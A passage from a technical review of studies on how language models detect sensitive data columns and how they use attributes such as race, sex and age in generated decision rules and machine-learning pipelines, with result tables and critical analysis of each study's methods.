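If the model picks a type, it then grades the column in context as non-sensitive, moderately sensitive or highly sensitive. For this step it receives the whole table's column names, five sample rows and the types already detected. A full name is highly sensitive because it identifies someone. Demographic information is moderately sensitive because it could identify someone in combination with other columns. For scoring, moderately and highly sensitive columns both count as sensitive.

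Telkamp and Hulsebos tested this on 66 anonymised tables with 2,061 columns from GitTables, a collection of tables from GitHub. They labelled each column's type and sensitivity by hand. The language models were fairly small, and all are now superseded. For comparison, they also ran Presidio and Google's commercial Data Loss Prevention service, which treat every match as sensitive.

| System | Types only: precision / recall | Detect, then reflect: precision / recall | Reflect without types: precision / recall |
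|---|---|---|---|
| Google Data Loss Prevention | 53% / 63% | – | – |
| Presidio | 52% / 62% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% / 64% | 94% / 63% | 96% / 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% / 82% | 80% / 79% | 88% / 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% / 94% | 75% / 81% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% / 87% | 75% / 87% | 74% / 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% / 97% | 73% / 94% | 76% / 89% |

Qwen3 14B found 94% of the sensitive columns, compared with 63% for Google's service. *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI* (Telkamp, Rabier and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives enough detail to convert these percentages into column counts. The tables contain 288 sensitive columns, so Qwen3 14B found 271 and missed 17. Reflection cut its false alarms from roughly 215 to 99 but led to nine additional misses.

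The improvement over the older tools depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini also reached only 63%, missing 106 sensitive columns, though it raised only about a dozen false alarms. It mostly struggled to name the types. When the researchers supplied the correct types and asked it only to judge sensitivity, its recall was 94% and its precision 93%. They therefore used a version of Qwen3 8B trained on 1,000 labelled examples to name the types, and GPT-4o-mini to judge sensitivity. This combination had a precision of 90% and a recall of 86%.

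The last column of the table gives the results without type detection, when the model judged sensitivity directly from the whole data table. This version is closest to FairAgent, which recommends attributes from a summary of the data table without first assigning each column a type. Recall fell by between 4 and 9 percentage points for all four models tested. Telkamp and Hulsebos describe type detection as a significant improvement, but removing it sometimes raised precision. Gemma 2's F1 score was slightly higher without it, at 0.81 compared with 0.80.

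Even so, asking about each column separately might suit a fairness review, where recall is the priority, but the list of types would have to fit the task. "Housing", for example, matches none of the 27 types, so a model that correctly answered "None" would never assess whether housing matters in a lending decision.

### How many of the columns describe groups

The 27 types overlap with fairness more than the word "privacy" might suggest. They include gender, ethnic group, religious group, disability, sexuality and marital status. Telkamp and colleagues also report how many columns of each type the tables contain:

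| Type of column | In the tables | Labelled sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Generic identifier | 216 | 26 |
| Person's name | 93 | 92 |
| Street address | 38 | 35 |
| Email address | 31 | 30 |
| Ethnic group | 18 | 17 |
| Date of birth | 17 | 17 |
| Gender | 14 | 11 |
| Marital status | 1 | 1 |

Ethnic group, date of birth, gender and marital status account for 46 of the 288 sensitive columns, or 16%. The list of counts has no columns for disability, religion or sexuality. The overall recall therefore depends mostly on names, addresses, identifiers and contact details. Qwen3 14B missed 17 sensitive columns, which is also the number of sensitive ethnic-group columns, so it could have missed all of the ethnic-group columns and still scored 94%. It probably did not, but neither version of the study gives the recall for each type.

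The labels also reflect a privacy purpose. Three of the 14 gender columns count as non-sensitive, presumably because nobody could use them to identify a person in those tables. A fairness reviewer might still need them, because a hiring table can show that women receive fewer offers even if it cannot identify anyone. A model that flagged all 14 would lose precision on this test, even though the reviewer would want those columns flagged.

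Telkamp and colleagues found that models missed personal information that appeared as categories or binary codes, such as race codes. The residency code in German Credit's "job" column poses the same problem. Showing a model the values does not help if it cannot interpret the codes.

### Supplying written rules

No general list of sensitive data types covers every reason that data can be sensitive. A hospital's location, for example, is harmless in most countries but may be dangerous to publish during a war. Telkamp and Hulsebos handle such cases with retrieve-then-detect, a procedure that gives the model written rules for the setting in which people will use the data.

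The system was tested with experts from the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data. Aid organisations working in a country often have an information-sharing protocol, a document that specifies which kinds of data are sensitive there. GPT-4o-mini extracted the rules from these protocols in advance. For each table, the system retrieves the rules for the relevant country, or a general template if there are none. A language model then receives the rules, the column names and five rows, assigns each column one of four sensitivity levels, and cites the passage that supports its decision.

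The researchers built nine artificial tables containing sensitive information and added 14 real, published tables without any. They scored whole tables, counting a table as sensitive if at least one of its columns was. Without the rules, every model flagged all nine sensitive tables but also many harmless ones.

| Model | Precision without rules | Precision with rules | Recall with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
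| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 69% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 43% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56% | 64% | 100% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the rules reduced the number of false alarms from ten tables to four. Qwen3 8B went from seven to two, but it also began to miss two of the nine sensitive tables. Gemma 3 became slightly worse, although the paper says that the rules "consistently" improve precision. With so few tables, one extra false alarm lowers precision by about three percentage points. (Flagging everything had a precision of 37.5%, which fits nine sensitive tables out of 24, although the paper counts 23.)

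The design favours giving the model rules, because the researchers wrote the sensitive tables to match the same protocols they gave it. The experiment shows that models can apply a list when that list is also used for scoring. All the sensitive tables were artificial and all the harmless ones were real, so the models may have picked up on other differences between them. But those differences cannot easily explain an improvement when the same model sees the same tables with rules added.

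A fairness tool could use the same procedure by retrieving the American credit statute for a loan table and the health rule for a hospital table. Someone still has to choose which rules to supply, and that choice is disputed.

Two humanitarian data experts also reviewed the explanations and found them accurate and useful. In one example, the model did not flag a column on suppliers from Iran, citing a rule that permits facility data at national or regional level. A reviewer can check that citation against the protocol, which is easier than checking a statement that a column "may raise fairness concerns".

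### Taking away the values

These experiments do not show how much a model can infer from names alone. GPT-4o received ten values for each column, and detect-then-reflect supplies five values, followed by five rows of the table. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4o's success to the dataset description and the other column names, but they did not run the model without that context.

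In one run, Telkamp and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the column name. Its average F1 score for choosing among the 27 types was 0.28, compared with 0.42 when it also had five values from the column. Without the values, recall fell from 37% to 25% and precision from 58% to 39%. Giving it ten values instead of five raised the F1 score only to 0.45, so the first few values seem to provide most of the benefit.

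This independent test of names alone is limited. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest score of all the language models compared, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.86 when given five values. The researchers did not test the better models without values. Choosing the exact type is also harder than deciding whether to flag a column. A model that labels a column of surnames as a generic identifier gets the type wrong but still detects personal data.

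In *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, Helwig (2026) instead removed the column names and kept the values. Models had to recover the meaning of database columns, and their score was roughly the share of the words in human-written documentation that they reproduced. In one comparison, a model scored 0.752 with the real names and 0.074 with meaningless ones. That drop is very large, though this scoring method probably exaggerates the importance of names, because documentation often repeats words from the column name.

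Names can also be misleading. Helwig designed seven columns so that anyone relying on their names would misclassify all of them. Four had names such as "credit_card_number" and "ssn" but contained ordinary numbers or text, and three had names such as "c7" but contained valid card numbers, bank account numbers or email addresses. A program that checked only the values classified all seven correctly.

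The program could recognise a payment card number because its last digit is calculated from the others. Race and disability data have no such check digit, and values like 0 and 1 could mean many things. Even among ordinary columns, Helwig found that only three of 39,157 in public tables passed such a check.

### Tests with only the schema

A detector that never sees the values is useful to companies because it can search their databases without access to the personal data inside them. The privacy software company Ethyca sells one, which Paré (2025) describes in *Engineering an LLM Data Classifier for Enterprise Privacy Governance*. The language model receives column names, data types and sometimes a description of the table, and assigns privacy-related data categories from a published list.

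According to Ethyca, precision, recall and F1 all rose from about 50% to over 80% on a deliberately difficult benchmark of about 2,000 columns. The initial version used a very simple prompt. Paré then made three main changes, all without retraining the model. The system sent a separate request for each column, because models given a whole table labelled only a few columns. It asked the model to discuss the relevant considerations before answering, which helped the model distinguish a business's location from a person's. Paré also made vague category definitions more precise.

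FairAgent's developers could try all three changes in their own prompts. Ethyca's figures need some caution, however, because the company sells the product and supplied the benchmark's artificial schemas. Paré first labelled the columns alone, then reviewed every case where a language model disagreed, and the number of labelled fields rose from 449 to 825. These corrections probably improved the reference labels, but they also brought them closer to what language models tend to answer. Paré repeatedly adjusted the prompt using results from the benchmark and does not mention a separate set of columns for the final score. Ethyca reports well over 90% on its customers' data, which is confidential.

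Before working with Ethyca, Paré ran a similar test in *Sensitive Data Discovery with LLMs*, using the published description of the payment company Stripe's software interface, with 2,183 fields, as a substitute for a database schema. The best models reached about 79% recall and 81% precision, excluding ambiguous tags, which made up about a fifth of the total. These models recognised a field called "whatsapp" as a phone number, which a word list could easily miss. Some models flagged "secondary_color", with the explanation that colour preferences might help identify someone. Of the 18 categories, only date of birth directly describes a characteristic on the American credit statute's list.

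Hong, An and colleagues reported a stronger result from outside Ethyca in *PseuDRAGON* (November 2026). They tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the schemas of nine financial tables reconstructed from those of a Korean institution. The model received names, data types and comments, plus any relevant passages retrieved from the institution's policies or from privacy law, but no values. In three runs over the same 92 columns, its F1 scores were 1.000, 1.000 and 0.985. Its only error was flagging a balance column as personal in the third run.

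The scores are so much higher than GPT-4o-mini's 0.28 partly because the task was easier. The model only had to classify columns by whether they identified a customer or account holder. The 92 columns share 25 distinct names, and the comments presumably helped with abbreviations such as "WD_ACNO", a withdrawal account number. The retrieved passages may have mattered less, because the model's answers agreed across runs for 91 of the 92 columns, even though the passages changed between runs for 18 columns and were sometimes missing for nine of those.

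None of the 25 names refers to a group characteristic such as sex, age or ethnicity. The test shows that a good model can apply a clear definition to a documented schema without seeing the data. It doesn't show whether the model would do as well with a definition that depends on past discrimination and the decision being made.

Hong and colleagues also asked eight practitioners from two Korean financial institutions to judge the same columns. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.725 to 1.000. Every column that at least five of the eight flagged was personal according to the reference, but this majority vote found only 25 of the 32 personal columns. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as personal. One practitioner found all 32 but also flagged five columns of company registration numbers, which the institution does not count as personal. That person may have understood the columns but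 applied a different rule.

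## Credit, income and recidivism code: which attributes a model treats as sensitive

You can find out what a language model treats as sensitive by asking it to label columns. A less direct way is to ask it for a program that makes decisions about people, then check which columns affect the outcome. A model that treats sex as sensitive might leave it out of the program without being told to. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, ran such a test on GPT-4o using the German Credit, Adult and COMPAS datasets. COMPAS contains records about American criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

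### Changing one attribute at a time

GPT-4o received a task and a list of column names, and wrote a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each person. The function applies rules the model wrote, with no training on past cases. Chen and colleagues collected 100 functions for each dataset and prompt.

They ran each function on everyone in the dataset, changed one attribute of each person to its other possible values, and ran the function again. (For this purpose they sorted ages into ranges, such as 17–25 and 26–35 in Adult.) If A_p is the attribute under test, A_u stands for all the others, and v₁ and v₂ are two values of A_p, the function is biased for that person when

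Func(A_u, A_p = v₁) ≠ Func(A_u, A_p = v₂).

For example, an applicant with the same savings, job and loan might be a bad risk as a woman and a good risk as a man.

The function as a whole counts as biased if the change alters the results of more than 10% of people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold. They took 20% as an upper bound from the American "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's rate suggests discrimination in hiring. They regarded effects on a few per cent of people as noise, so they chose a figure in between. The analogy is loose, because the four-fifths rule compares selection rates between groups, while their test compares the same person's results under two descriptions.

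The code bias score is the share of functions that count as biased:

CBS = N_b / N,

where N_b is the number of biased functions and N the number of all functions. If 30 of 100 functions are biased on sex, the score for sex is 0.30.

Functions can score zero and still use the attribute. The COMPAS table has 2,539 distinct records after cleaning, so a function could change the results of 250 people according to race and still count as unbiased. The test also misses proxies. A function for Adult could leave out sex but give extra points to anyone whose "relationship" is "husband". Changing only the sex column would then have no effect.

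### What GPT-4o left out

In the main experiment, GPT-4o could choose which columns to treat as essential. The table compares the scores from that experiment with those from three variations: a prompt that made GPT-4o first list the attributes it would need, GPT-4o with web search, and Google's Gemini.

| Dataset and attribute | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, listing needs first | GPT-4o with web search | Gemini |
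|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Adult: age | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adult: marital status | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Adult: sex | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Adult: race | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult: region | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS: age | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS: race | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

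"Region" is apparently Adult's native-country column. In German Credit, Chen and colleagues treated only sex as protected. They cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's equal treatment act for that choice, but both laws also cover age. Age scored 0.94 on German Credit.

A second measure suggests that the zero for race on Adult did not hide many small effects below the 10% threshold. For each person, the researchers recorded the smallest change in an attribute that altered the result, as a fraction of the attribute's possible values, or 1 if no change did. The averages were 0.998 for race, 0.997 for region, 0.835 for sex, 0.707 for age and 0.569 for marital status. Chen and colleagues conclude that marital status had the strongest influence. The measure is biased toward that answer, because a change of sex can't score below 1/2, while a change among Adult's seven marital statuses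 can score 1/7. But marital status still ranks above sex when the averages are converted to the share of cases in which each attribute altered the result, which is about 50% for marital status, about 33% for sex and well under 1% for race.

### Recognised as sensitive, or merely unhelpful?

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o handles widely recognised attributes carefully but needs more guidance on less recognised ones. They describe sex as commonly treated as protected, and age as protected only in some settings.

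The low scores for race fit this reading, but the high scores for sex do not. Sex is one of the best-known grounds of discrimination, yet 78 of 100 income functions and 74 of 100 recidivism functions gave different results for men and women. On COMPAS, sex scored only slightly lower than age.

GPT-4o may simply have left out columns that seemed unhelpful. The German Credit results allow a partial check, because Chen and colleagues tested every column as if it were protected. They did this once with a prompt that required GPT-4o to use all the columns and once with a free choice:

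| German Credit column | All columns required | Free choice | Free choice with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Job | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Sex | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Saving accounts | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Checking account | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Purpose | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Duration | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Credit amount | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

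When GPT-4o had a free choice, the score for sex fell from 0.62 to 0.21. This may not reflect caution about sex, because the scores for housing and job fell further, and Chen and colleagues do not treat either as protected. They say that GPT-4o left out columns it considered unnecessary, and sex may have been one of them. With web search, the score for the loan's purpose then went from 0.73 to 0.00, and the score for savings from 0.26 to 1.00. Because the scores for ordinary columns can change this much, it is risky to read a fairness judgement into any single low score.

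The result for race on COMPAS is the hardest to explain with the recognition theory. When GPT-4o first listed the attributes it would need and then saw the available columns, the score for race jumped from 0.07 to 0.80. Nothing in the prompt's wording made race less sensitive, so a model that had been avoiding race on principle should have kept avoiding it. On Adult, the same prompt left race at 0.04. Chen and colleagues conclude that the available columns influence GPT-4o more than its own list does, but this doesn't explain why the race scores differ between the two datasets.

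A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a prompt stating that race strongly predicts the outcome in this table. If the model had left race out only because the column seemed useless, the model would probably start using race.

### A second model, and access to the web

Gemini's scores follow nearly the same pattern as GPT-4o's, with the largest difference for race on COMPAS. The paper does not specify the Gemini version. The agreement suggests that the pattern is not specific to one company's model. But both models were probably trained on a lot of text about the same three datasets, so the agreement may not extend to unfamiliar data.

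Web search lowered the scores for sex on all three tables and the score for marital status from 0.93 to 0.22, while the score for age rose to 1.00 on both Adult and COMPAS. On COMPAS, fewer functions were biased on sex, but a typical function changed the results of more people. It is unclear what GPT-4o looked up, so it may have found advice about discrimination or just a different method for predicting reoffending.

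### Telling the model which attribute is protected

One prompt reduced all nine bias scores in the first table to 0.00. It explained what protected attributes are, named the one under test, and asked GPT-4o to choose its columns with that in mind. GPT-4o can evidently act on this information, but a person had to identify the protected attribute, which a tool like FairAgent is supposed to do itself.

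Chen and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing bias, starting from the free-choice prompt:

- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Before writing the code, GPT-4o had to explain which attributes were necessary and which it should avoid as unnecessary.
- **Examples.** GPT-4o saw three earlier functions that had passed the test for the attribute in question. One left the attribute out, and two accepted it as an input without letting it affect the result.
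- **Examples with reasons.** Each of the three examples came with an explanation. One for sex reads: "Sex is a protected attribute and is not necessary for this task".
- **Three agents.** One agent wrote the function, a second judged whether it was biased after seeing the share of people affected, and a third revised it, for up to five rounds.

| Dataset and attribute | Starting score | Step by step | Examples | Examples with reasons | Three agents |
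|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult: age | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Adult: marital status | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Adult: sex | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS: age | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS: race | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

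The paper's text gives 0.11 instead of 0.21 for sex on COMPAS with step-by-step reasoning. On Adult, the scores for race and region stayed at zero, except that region rose to 0.03 with three agents.

Chen and colleagues see these results as further support for their reading, because sex responded to every strategy and age mostly did not. Marital status is a problem for that argument. Step-by-step reasoning cut marital status from 0.93 to 0.08 but left age at 0.89, and marital status is hardly the better-known ground of discrimination. Both appear in the American credit statute, and only age appears in the health rule. The reasoning instruction was also about necessity, not fairness. GPT-4o could easily classify marital status as unnecessary for predicting income, whereas age is informative about a person's career. The usefulness explanation therefore fits the difference between marital status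 and age better.

Examples of acceptable code left the score for age on Adult at 0.92, and it fell to 0.06 only when the examples came with reasons. The reasons were that the attribute was protected and that it had little or no role in the task, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two statements. The earlier prompt named the attribute as protected and brought every score to zero, which suggests that the first statement was enough.

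### Earlier models and other tasks

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several studies of even older models found a similar gap between race and age. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also reported a code bias score, but counted a function as biased if changing the attribute altered any result in the tests. GPT-4 scored 39.5% for age, 38.9% for gender and 3.0% for race. The race figure is probably too low, because the paper's list of columns includes race only for the income data, so at most 93 of the 334 tasks let the model use it. GPT-4's ten race-biased functions would be about 11% of those.

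Huang and colleagues also told the models that six attributes, including age, gender and race, were protected. GPT-4 Turbo's score for gender fell from 33.5% to 1.8%, but its score for age fell only from 51.8% to 21.0%. When they gave GPT-3.5 its own biased functions, it detected the bias in 39% of the gender-biased functions and 19% of the age-biased ones. This is better evidence for the recognition theory than the omissions, because the model had to detect the bias in finished code.

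Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, tested GPT-4o and ten other models on code for hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. They found less bias on gender and race than on age, parents' income and insurance status, and they attribute the difference to gender and race being better studied. Here too, that explanation is hard to separate from the possibility that a model treats insurance status as relevant to arranging treatment.

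Marital status does not always score as high as it did on Adult. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 343 tasks involving benefits, licences, hobbies and other matters. GPT-3.5 scored 17.6% for marital status and 31.3% for age, and all four models scored lower for race than for age. Step-by-step reasoning increased bias in two of the models, including GPT-3.5, whose share of programs with any bias rose from 60.6% to 72.7%. The prompt told the models to consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", but did not name an attribute or ask which ones were necessary.

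Rabbi and colleagues had more success with a system in which GPT-3.5 first uses the task description to sort every input into "required" or "restricted". Anything the task doesn't explicitly need is restricted by default, so the model doesn't have to recognise it as sensitive. After three rounds of review and repair, the share of biased programs fell from 48.4% to 16.9%. Nearly all of the remaining bias concerned employment status, which the reviewing agent tended to accept as relevant when it appeared alongside income. Rabbi and colleagues do not report how often the initial sorting was correct.

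### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' exact test on a newer model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to current practice in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, testing nine open models, some of which reason at length before answering. They used the tasks from FairCoder and counted a program as biased if it gave different groups different points. Reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, but the effect varied widely. The share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and rose from 60% to 64% for Qwen3-8B.

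The four models whose bias fell most also had by far the largest drops in code quality, of 24% to 70%. A program with no working points system would pass this bias check, so part of the improvement may come from worse code. Sensible reasoning also didn't guarantee fair code. One model wrote that it should be careful about bias, then added a point for applicants who were male or from a minority.

Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on the three tables Chen and colleagues used, plus four more. Sensitive attributes influenced the decision in about 59% of the hand-written rules, counting any use of the attribute, however few people it affected. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, much like GPT-4o, made no significant use of race in its rules for predicting income, but it included race in 94% of the machine-learning pipelines it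 wrote for the same task.

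## Machine-learning pipelines: recognising a sensitive attribute and using it anyway

Anyone who reads a hand-written rule can see how a person's sex affects the result. Most real decision systems instead come from a pipeline, a program that loads a table, selects the feature columns, trains a model on past cases and makes predictions. Sex may appear in the program only once, in a list of inputs, and the training data determines its effect. Bui and colleagues asked the same language models to write both kinds of program, which shows which columns a language model will use as inputs when nobody has said which are sensitive.

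### Seven tables with some useless columns

The researchers used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Law School and three other tables, on violent crime rates, employee performance and health insurance charges. Each prompt described a task and listed the column names with descriptions, but included no data. The model could use any of the columns. The researchers prepared 50 versions of each task with GPT-5.1's help and randomised the column order. Half of the requests asked for conditional statements, and half asked for a particular type of trained model, such as a random forest or logistic regression.

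Every table had two or three sensitive columns, which the researchers took from the fairness literature, and at most 11 ordinary ones. They inserted race and sex into German Credit. The seven tables had 20 sensitive columns in total: age and sex six times each, race five times, and foreign birth, city and region once each. Each table also had three irrelevant columns, for an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number.

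Bui and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, one of the ten models under test, read each program and list the inputs that influence the program's decision. They did not run the programs. Gemma's lists were 98% accurate on 126 programs that one of the researchers had annotated by hand. The table shows how often a sensitive column was among the listed inputs.

| Language model | Hand-written rules | Pipelines |
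|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 74.4% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 64.4% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 41.3% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 73.0% | 91.9% |
| Phi-4 | 51.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.9% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| Average | 58.7% | 88.3% |

The abstract of the published paper gives slightly different averages, 59.2% and 87.7%, but not different enough to matter. None of the ten models is a leading one today, and only GPT-5 Mini is proprietary.

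Bui and colleagues also report that 196 of the 200 combinations of model, table and column showed statistically significant use of the column in pipelines. This test is easy to pass because they compared each combination with a model that practically never uses the column, so the averages are more informative.

### Keeping race and dropping favourite colour

Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive columns but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones, so copying the whole column list into every pipeline can't explain its use of sensitive columns. In one of its pipelines for predicting crime rates, it left out favourite colour and kept "race" and "foreigners".

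Bui and colleagues conclude that including sensitive attributes is "a deliberate choice rather than an inability to filter information". The claim that the model can filter information is well supported, but "deliberate" goes further than the evidence because it suggests that the model considered the fairness problem and included the attributes anyway. The prompt ended with an instruction to use only useful attributes. A model that selected attributes only for usefulness would drop favourite colour, keep race and produce the same figures.

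The paper compares sensitive columns only with irrelevant ones and doesn't give the rate for ordinary columns. If Llama kept 89% of those too, sensitivity made no difference to its choices. If it kept 99%, sensitivity made it at least slightly less likely to keep a column.

### Why the rules used fewer sensitive columns

Another experiment suggests that the lower figure for hand-written rules reflects the number of other columns available, rather than reluctance to write an explicit condition on race. The researchers varied the number of non-sensitive columns in the crime table from 5 to 90. Llama's rules used the sensitive columns 90% of the time when there were 5 others, but only 20% of the time when there were 90. For its pipelines, the figure fell only from 95% to 93%.

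Adding a column to a pipeline takes one more word in a list, but a hand-written rule needs a separate condition for each column, which leaves less room for others. Race may therefore be left out of a long set of rules for lack of room, as many harmless columns are.

Bui and colleagues attribute the difference to how models approach pipelines as a task. They point out that it persists when the model writes only the first step, which loads the data. When told not to use sensitive attributes, models used them 63% of the time on average in this short version, compared with 47% for rules and 70% for an elaborate pipeline with tuning and evaluation. But the short version still contains a list of columns, so competition for space could explain this result equally well.

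### One name for different scores

These results look very different from those for GPT-4o, whose decision functions for Adult were almost unaffected by race. Both studies report a code bias score but define it differently. Chen and colleagues use a 10% threshold for changed results, while Bui and colleagues count any program in which the column influences the decision, however slightly. Both studies take the name from Huang and colleagues, whose score lies in between because it counts any changed result.

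Suppose a function adds a point for people of one race, and this changes the outcome for 4% of the people in the table. Chen and colleagues would count the function as unbiased, while Bui and colleagues would count it as biased. Any function that Chen and colleagues count as biased would also count as biased for Bui and colleagues, because a column that changes results must influence the decision. So for the same set of programs, Bui and colleagues' score would be equal or higher, apart from errors in reading the code.

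The counting rule doesn't explain much of the contrast over race, however, because even small effects of race were rare in GPT-4o's functions. The type of program seems to matter more. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B left race out of its income rules but included it in nearly all its income pipelines, under the same counting rule. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, because GPT-4o had to choose essential columns, while the other models only had to avoid useless ones.

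The two studies define bias differently, so their results don't show that the pipelines discriminate more than GPT-4o's rules. A model trained on Adult might receive race as an input but give it almost no weight, if education, occupation and working hours already carry most of the information about income. Changing a person's race would then alter very few predictions, so the pipeline would count as biased in one study but not in the other. Neither study trained the pipelines and applied the 10% test to them.

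### Testing recognition separately

Bui and colleagues tested whether the models used sensitive columns because they did not recognise them as sensitive. They gave the models finished code and asked whether it used a sensitive attribute.

The test set had 280 hand-written rules and 280 pipelines. Half of each group used sensitive attributes and half did not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the half that did, the researchers took 20 programs with at least two sensitive attributes for each of the seven tables from the earlier experiment. Too few programs naturally avoided sensitive attributes, so the researchers had the models write new ones from prompts with the sensitive columns removed. The numbers add up only if each model had a separate test set, which suggests that each model judged its own code.

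The models answered yes or no under three prompts:

- The first told them to label the code positive if and only if it used sensitive attributes in its decision logic.
- The second added a definition of sensitive attributes, as demographic characteristics related to legally protected status.
- The third also gave examples, including race, age and sex.

Averaged over nine models, accuracy on rules and accuracy on pipelines differed by less than 1.2 percentage points under every prompt. The difference could also be this small if the models were equally poor at both. The paper shows the accuracies themselves only as unlabelled bars on a scale from 50% to 100%, and its text gives no exact values. However, Bui and colleagues describe detection as relatively straightforward with the right prompt, which implies that the accuracies were well above guessing.

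They conclude that models recognise sensitive attributes as well in pipelines as in rules, but use them far more often in pipelines. A failure to recognise the attributes therefore can't explain the difference.

This test is easier than choosing sensitive columns from a schema. A model had to give one answer for a whole program, without naming any column, and every positive example contained at least two sensitive attributes. Given the columns in the seven tables, any such pair must include race, sex or age. The third prompt lists exactly those three words, so a model could pass by searching for them. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise "city" or "region" as sensitive.

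The reference labels could also penalise a sensible answer. In the crime table, they mark the columns for race and foreign birth as sensitive but not "agePct12t21", apparently the share of residents aged 12 to 21, so a model that objected to a program using this column would lose a point.

### What instructions changed

The instructions in the main experiment did not mention fairness. Bui and colleagues repeated it with increasingly precise instructions, leaving out GPT-5 Mini to save computing costs, so the averages below are for the other nine models.

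| Added instruction | Rules, average | Pipelines, average | Pipelines, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 89% | 89% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% | 86% |
| Avoid biased code, thinking step by step | 48% | 82% | 67% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% | 57% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, thinking step by step | 41% | 58% | 46% |

Asking for unbiased code had almost no effect on the pipelines. Explicitly banning sensitive attributes helped more, but Llama still included more than half of them. When the researchers then listed the forbidden columns by name (race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city and region), Llama's figure fell to 4.2%. Of the three other models they tried, Qwen2.5 72B fell from 78.7% to 2.9% and Gemma 3 from 71.2% to 9.3%, but CodeGemma, which is much smaller, fell only from 98.8% to 76.2%.

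The difference between 57% and 4% is probably the study's most important result for a tool that has to find the sensitive columns itself. Llama had to decide which columns were sensitive under the general ban, whereas the researchers had already decided this for the specific one. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the decision-code study, where naming the protected attribute reduced every bias score to zero.

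Under the general ban, models may still use some sensitive columns because they don't classify them as sensitive. A model that applied the term "sensitive attributes" only to race and sex would remove 11 of the 20 columns and keep age, city, region and foreign birth, scoring 45%. With the ban and step-by-step thinking, six of the nine models scored between 40% and 47%. The paper doesn't break these scores down by column, so we can't tell whether those models applied the term this way.

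It can't be the whole explanation. In one example under the ban, Llama said it had left out favourite colour and favourite prime number because they might not be relevant to the prediction, but it kept race and foreigners without comment. Although it had been instructed about sensitivity, Llama gave a reason based on usefulness, which is how it seems to have chosen columns when there was no ban.

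Feedback on finished code seems to reduce bias more than a warning in advance. In Huang and colleagues' study, 59.9% of GPT-4's functions were biased on at least one attribute. An instruction to avoid bias reduced this to 36.2%. When GPT-4 also received the bias test results and had to correct its code, the share fell to 10.5%. The test results show a specific problem in a specific function, so the model has less to work out.

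Another approach is to correct the model's reasoning before it writes code. Sun and colleagues trained a small detector on labelled examples to find biased passages of reasoning, then had the model rewrite them and produce code from the corrected version. This reduced the share of biased programs by 84% on average. Their results also show that either the reasoning or the code can be biased without the other. On medical tasks, reasoning that GPT-5.1 judged to be biased led to biased code in 56% of cases.

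Bui and colleagues suggest combining the two abilities they measured. A model would check the code before deployment and warn the user about any sensitive attributes it found, and the user would then forbid those columns by name. This is sensible, but they tested the two parts separately. The recognition test produced a yes or no for each program, not a list of columns, and people wrote the list used in the successful ban.

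### Is using the column the same as being unfair?

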